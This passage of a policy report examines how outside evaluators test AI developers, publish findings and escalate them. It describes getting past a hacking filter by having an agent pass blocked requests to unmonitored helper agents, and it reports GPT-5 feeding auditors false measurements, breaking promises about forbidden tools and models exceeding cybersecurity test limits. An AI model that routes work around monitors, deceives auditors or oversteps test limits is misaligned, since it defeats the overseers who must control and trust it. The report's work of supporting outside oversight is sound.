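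If the company had wanted more time, it would have had to argue that publication would make attacks more likely. The Code doesn't specify who settles a disagreement about this. The researcher removed the best argument for a longer delay by offering to leave out the working prompts.

She would have had less protection if the company had rejected her application and she had run the tests from an ordinary paid account, because the ban on retaliation appears to cover only evaluators admitted under the measure. The company could then have closed her account for sending the same prompts that revealed the fault.

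### The case for a safe harbour

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that developers protect all good-faith researchers, including those they haven't selected. They found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this research. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended researchers' accounts. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator copied existing work, and gave him no warning or justification.

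Part of their evidence came from informal discussions with colleagues. They acknowledged that these discussions left out people who had been too worried to start such research, so the evidence may understate the problem.

The proposal has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure policy, for instance under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The company can't be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. A company's promise can't protect researchers from criminal prosecution, so governments would have to provide their own safe harbour for that.

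In the technical part, the company promises not to close researchers' accounts. Universities or non-profits could vet researchers in advance and give them traceable access, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Meta already uses the University of Michigan as a similar intermediary for research on its social media data.

Criminals could pose as researchers to gain protection. Under the proposal, protection depends on what people do, so anyone who used a finding to attack a hospital would lose it. That works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but less well for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to block a suspicious user before it knows what the user will do. Vetting researchers in advance handles this better than appeals do, but it could exclude those without the right connections.

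Outside researchers have changed a developer's policy in at least one documented case. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of Longpre and colleagues' proposal, though the researchers still found the policy's scope somewhat ambiguous. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

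In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), a security company, announced standard safe harbour terms for AI research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that the terms are voluntary and are also meant for people who study safety and unexpected behaviour. They help a researcher only if the company whose system she is testing has adopted them, so she should check before she starts.

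### Shared systems for reporting faults

A researcher who is safe from retaliation may still not know whom to tell about a flaw. At a workshop in October 2024, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind pointed out that a flaw in a model's API affects the developer and every company that builds products on it. Freedom to Tinker reports that he described his own disclosure process as little more than writing a paper and putting it online.

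*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI faults. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Most didn't ask for details that developers need, such as the exact model version and whether the person used it through a website or an API. The paper found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same fault. If the Kiswahili requests also got past three other companies' filters, the researcher in Nairobi would have to find and complete four different forms.

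FLARE-AI is a free tool intended to let people report a fault in an AI system to several organisations with one report. The person reporting first states whether the fault has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise they fill in at least six fields and choose which developers, security agencies and incident databases should receive the report. The tool doesn't keep a central copy, which makes it a less attractive target for criminals looking for unrepaired faults.

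The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Security researchers tried early versions of the reporting tool by submitting real faults they had found. The team then clarified terms and added "unknown" options. Several organisations have committed to receiving reports through the tool. The team hasn't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

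A shared form also can't settle disputes over whether something is a fault. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes that a panel of outside experts decide them, though it expects reporters and developers to resolve most cases themselves. Even with more reports, developers should be careful about using them to estimate how common a fault is because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, voluntary incident databases may favour events that attract publicity over the most likely or most severe ones.

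### Who is missing

Regional gaps in evaluation have causes besides limited computing power. Adan and colleagues describe a project in which hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans of unborn babies to test an AI system. Researchers in Barcelona designed the evaluation and analysed the results, while ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions received credit for collecting images. The study needed only one consumer-grade graphics card, so expensive hardware doesn't explain why the African partners didn't run it.

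Limited computing is a barrier for AI evaluators in Africa. A study of five African benchmarking projects cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of the continent's AI specialists have enough computing power. None of the five projects documented access to a model before its release. Without that access, evaluators can find faults only when it is too late to influence the release decision.

Of three projects that tested safety in African languages, only one, Kenya's tests on fraud and phishing, covered risks defined from African contexts. Another translated English tests, which may miss dangers that English speakers don't face.

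Ziosi and colleagues found that many companies' frameworks focus more on capabilities, such as helping with weapons, than on the settings in which people use models. They also cite research suggesting that letting developers select and pay their assessors favours quick numerical tests over slower studies of how AI affects people. Discrimination is easy to neglect under these conditions because it is hard to express as a single estimate of risk.

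A company can reach more people by paying for their time and for translation, and by offering remote access. It also has to let them choose some of the questions. In the hospital case, the company could invite the researcher in Nairobi to decide which harms next year's Kiswahili tests should cover, and give her enough computing power to run them herself before it releases the next model.

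## Publishing outside findings and acting on them

An outside finding reduces risk only if the developer acts on it, and the public can't tell whether the developer has done so without reading the finding. Either the evaluator or the developer can delay, weaken or drop the finding between the evaluator's first draft and the developer's decision.

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 an evaluator working inside the company from the hospital case finishes a draft report on the hacking filter. The company's AI agent can start helper agents. The filter checks what customers write to the main agent, but not what the main agent passes to its helpers. By asking the main agent to pass the work to its helpers, the evaluator got answers to 17 of 20 requests that the filter normally blocks. The company plans to start selling an upgraded model on 7 June.

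In 2026, METR found a similar gap in Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. The monitors did not cover calls to "subagents", and Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed this within 24 hours of METR pointing it out. An evaluator should report a fault like this immediately, without waiting for the draft.

### Checking the draft for mistakes

A developer knows its own systems better than an outside evaluator does, so it can catch errors in the evaluator's draft. Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results in 2025 before publishing their reports on each other's models. The evaluator can let the developer correct facts, comment on anything, or approve the whole text. Charnock and colleagues favour giving the developer a limited period to correct facts and request redactions, with the evaluator keeping control of the rest.

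Comments on a report often go beyond correcting facts. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after feedback from OpenAI. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But a change in emphasis can hide a finding even if the facts stay the same. If the evaluator in the hospital case agreed to open with the requests the filter blocked and put the 17 failures in an appendix, most readers would miss the failures.

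The company could also use the check to delay publication. If it disputed one small figure after another until 8 June, the finding would come out the day after the upgrade went on sale. The contract can prevent this by giving the company ten business days, until 15 March, to comment and letting the evaluator publish after that, with any remaining disagreement printed beside the finding. The evaluator should ask for all comments in writing and keep the first draft, so that a later reviewer can see what changed.

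### How much the public can read

Charnock and colleagues describe four levels of disclosure. The table applies them to the filter.

| What the evaluator publishes | What readers learn | How the finding can still get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that an assessment took place | Nobody outside knows to ask about it |
| A statement that the assessment took place | Its purpose and dates | Readers may assume that the filter passed |
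| A summary | The filter has a serious gap, and the company plans to close it | The two sides may leave out a near miss because it harmed nobody |
| A detailed report | 17 of 20 requests got through, how the evaluator tested them, and what it couldn't check | A long argument over redactions can hold up publication |

Some contracts might also include an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings as long as the purpose and dates of the assessment became public. This could persuade a nervous developer to host evaluators. But the developer would have the most reason to block the worst findings, so the published reports would make its safeguards look better than they are.

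Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, and say the developer should have no power to block them. The three-month interval matches California's default schedule for summaries of the risks from internal AI use. But an evaluator who found a serious fault the day after a report came out would have to wait three months for the next one, so the contract should also allow early notices.

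Developers have often reported outside findings in their own documents. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it includes outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves OpenAI to decide what is relevant. Evaluators can also publish their own accounts, which readers can compare with the developer's summary. Apollo Research reported in *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* that GPT-5 would sometimes give auditors false measurements and break explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, though it deceived less often than o3.

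### Secrets and conclusions

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed limits on redaction, which Charnock and colleagues largely adopt. A developer could remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. The commercial category is the easiest to stretch, because almost any evidence that a product is unsafe could hurt sales.

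Earlier arrangements gave developers more control over what was published. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish its *Frontier Risk Report* without needing their approval, but the public version leaves out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers can't always tell where evidence is missing.

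An evaluator can judge a redaction by asking what a criminal or competitor would gain from the passage, and whether readers would see the risk differently without it. Suppose the company in the hospital case asks to remove four passages.

| Passage | What a criminal or competitor would gain | What readers would lose | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording that makes the main agent pass on a blocked request | A working attack | Very little | Remove until the company has closed the gap |
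| "17 of 20 requests got through" | Little, without the wording | The size of the fault | Keep |
| "The company doesn't filter these messages because it would cost $40 million a year" | A clue to how heavily customers use the product | The reason for the gap | Remove the figure, keep "because of the cost" |
| "The company's claim that its filter stops these attacks is wrong" | Nothing | The conclusion | Keep |

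The company is protecting a secret in the first passage and hiding a conclusion in the fourth. The third contains both a secret and a conclusion, which the evaluator can separate by rewording the sentence. Such overlaps are common enough to cause problems. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can also be what readers need to judge a model's risk.

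Several redactions can together obscure a finding, even if each looks harmless alone. If the company removed both the wording and the numbers, readers would learn only that some requests got past the filter, which could mean one in a thousand or nearly all of them. If rewording can't solve the problem, the evaluator should state that the redactions affect the conclusion.

### The October 2026 dispute over editorial control

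In September 2026, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". CNBC reported that Anthropic also acknowledged that month that there were no standards for how embedded evaluators should report their findings.

Reuters reported in October that the companies had taken a different position in private. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared that embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals. One source said the talks covered having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Because so few evaluators are available, such a ban could leave some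 developers without one.

By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed, according to one person. Anthropic told Reuters that the report didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides built a working relationship. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, but that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

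The account of the negotiations depends on unnamed sources, but Anthropic confirmed on the record that it wanted to approve new evaluators' reports. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise, and if Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, the rule would cover Anthropic's first embedded team. OpenAI's denial doesn't rule out controlling a report through redactions, which a company can do without approving the full text. Reuters saw the kind of contract that some evaluators have already signed, which can bar them from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Whoever decides what is confidential under such a contract could control much of what evaluators publish.

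thezvi quotes Apollo Research's announcement of the terms OpenAI finally accepted in its agreements of 16 November. Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. These terms are close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend.

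A more restrictive term bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer said that a monitor had been off for a week and the logs didn't show it, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation, though it could tell readers if OpenAI refused. The rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but interviews are most useful for finding out what nobody wrote down, and the rule lets OpenAI keep that evidence out of the report.

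According to thezvi, Transluce won't be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. He welcomed the agreements as a first step but argued that they fell well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's Slack channels, for example, and can speak only to certain staff.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, during these negotiations, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. The two sides agree on these facts but disagree about the reason for the firings.

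Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

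Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. According to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*, the three researchers wrote to OpenAI that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

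OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and called this a "significant breach of trust". thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the company said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. OpenAI didn't publicly specify what else they had done.

Without those details, outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing legitimate work with an evaluator. Either way, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to outsiders. In a post quoted by CNBC, Balesni said former colleagues feared OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. That is his account of what they told him, but employees who are unsure what they're allowed to share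 will probably share less.

A developer can reduce this fear by giving staff a written list of what they may share with each evaluator and naming someone who can quickly approve anything else. If it later dismisses someone for breaking those rules, it should tell that person in writing what they shared and which rule they broke. Under Measure 8.3 of the EU Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the developer doesn't retaliate against people who inform the authorities about serious risks, but the measure doesn't clearly protect an employee who speaks to a private evaluator.

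Balesni and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. But according to thezvi, all three researchers saw the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni wrote that in his last week he had watched evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why the evaluators needed to if Altman had already promised access.

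### Connecting a finding to the release decision

Under Measure 1.1 of the EU Code, a company explains in its framework whether and how outside input affects its decisions. This doesn't include independent evaluations, which Measure 7.2 covers separately for each model. The company must describe in its Model Report how it decided to proceed, and whether and how independent evaluators' input informed that decision.

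The company in the hospital case would therefore have to account for the evaluator's work in the Model Report it approves on 2 June. It could write that the finding made no difference, but it would still have to justify in detail why it accepts the risk. Under Measure 4.2, it may proceed only if it has determined that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, its options include withholding or restricting the upgrade, or adding safeguards and assessing the risk again. It may also have to restrict, withdraw or recall the model already on sale.

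Measure 7.4 requires the company's Model Report to include or link to any available reports by independent evaluators and outside security reviewers. Including a report doesn't mean that the company agrees with it. The AI Office receives the Model Report with only the redactions that national security law requires, so it may see more than the public does.

But the company has to attach outside reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. If its contract made the evaluator's findings confidential, it could cite the contract to justify leaving them out. The contract should therefore let the evaluator send its full report to the AI Office. The Code already lets a company arrange for evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access and resources they had.

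The public has a weaker right to the information. Under Measure 10.2, a company has to publish a summary of its Model Report only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish the evaluator's report.

### Responding, retesting and escalating

Charnock and colleagues want the developer to publish a response to each report. The response would state which recommendations the developer will adopt, with a plan and timeline, and why it rejects any others. The developer would then publish regular updates on its progress.

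Even a widely read finding can be neglected if the company's response to it is vague. A statement such as "We are strengthening our safeguards" gives readers nothing to check. The company in the hospital case could instead promise that by 12 April the filter will read every message to a helper agent, name the executive responsible, and invite the evaluator to test the filter the following week.

If the assessment has already ended, the evaluator may not find out whether the company fixed anything until its next visit, so the contract should guarantee access for a retest. The retest should use new wording.

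If the company doesn't act on a finding, the evaluator needs someone else to report it to. METR's public report on its pilot at Anthropic describes no formal process for doing this. Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings, but METR would have had no agreed next step if Anthropic had refused. Charnock and colleagues recommend sending findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. Serious or unresolved concerns would then go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

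The senior employee may have reasons to play down a finding, or too little authority to delay a profitable release. An oversight body can help only if it is independent of management and can order changes. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators should eventually be able to take the most serious unresolved cases to a government body, with a largely unredacted report. They leave this out of their starting recommendations, partly because a company may refuse to host evaluators who can report it to the government. They also want evaluators who report wrongdoing to be protected from retaliation by the developer and by their own employer.

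They don't define when a concern becomes serious or unresolved enough to escalate. A company could therefore delay escalation for months by describing the problem as "under review". Fixed dates would be harder to avoid. In the hospital case, the contract could require that the finding go to the board if the gap is still open on 12 April, and to the AI Office if it is still open on 24 May, two weeks before the upgrade goes on sale.

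A government can also act without a referral from an evaluator. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet.

### What outside findings have changed

Anthropic's repair of its subagent monitoring is the clearest case of an outside finding changing a safeguard. But the decision was probably easy, because the repair was quick and didn't delay a product.

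Outsiders have held back at least one release. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the general public yet because of concerns about cyberattacks, according to reports summarised in Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (2026). Altman reportedly told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview period and he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later. Similar concerns had blocked Anthropic's Fable earlier that month.

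Both cases show that a government can delay a release. They are weaker evidence that an evaluator's report can do so, because officials with power over the companies made the decision. Hashim also pointed out that the government had no defined standard for when a model was safe to release, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the delay was justified or had lasted long enough.

Outside tests have also changed how evaluators work. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. AISI has since tightened its rules on internet access, which made testing safer but changed the evaluators' practice more than OpenAI's.

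It is harder to show that a developer overruled an evaluator. OpenAI released GPT-5 after Apollo found that it sometimes deceived people, though less than o3 did. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes independent evaluations as a supplement to the tests the company runs under its Preparedness Framework. An unfavourable outside result therefore doesn't automatically stop a release. To show that OpenAI overruled Apollo, someone would need to know what Apollo recommended and why OpenAI disagreed.

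There is better evidence of a developer narrowing what evaluators examine. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour at OpenAI and asked to analyse internal incidents. For the first phase, OpenAI agreed to let METR assess its largest reinforcement learning run, and acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but a problem elsewhere in the company could go unexamined.

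These few cases can't show how often outside findings change decisions. Companies are more likely to publicise a quick repair than a warning they ignored, and confidentiality terms can keep such warnings secret. The AI Office could get a better count from the explanations companies must give under Measure 7.2. It could publish, without naming any company, how many Model Reports described an outside finding that changed a decision, how many described one that didn't, and what reasons the companies gave.
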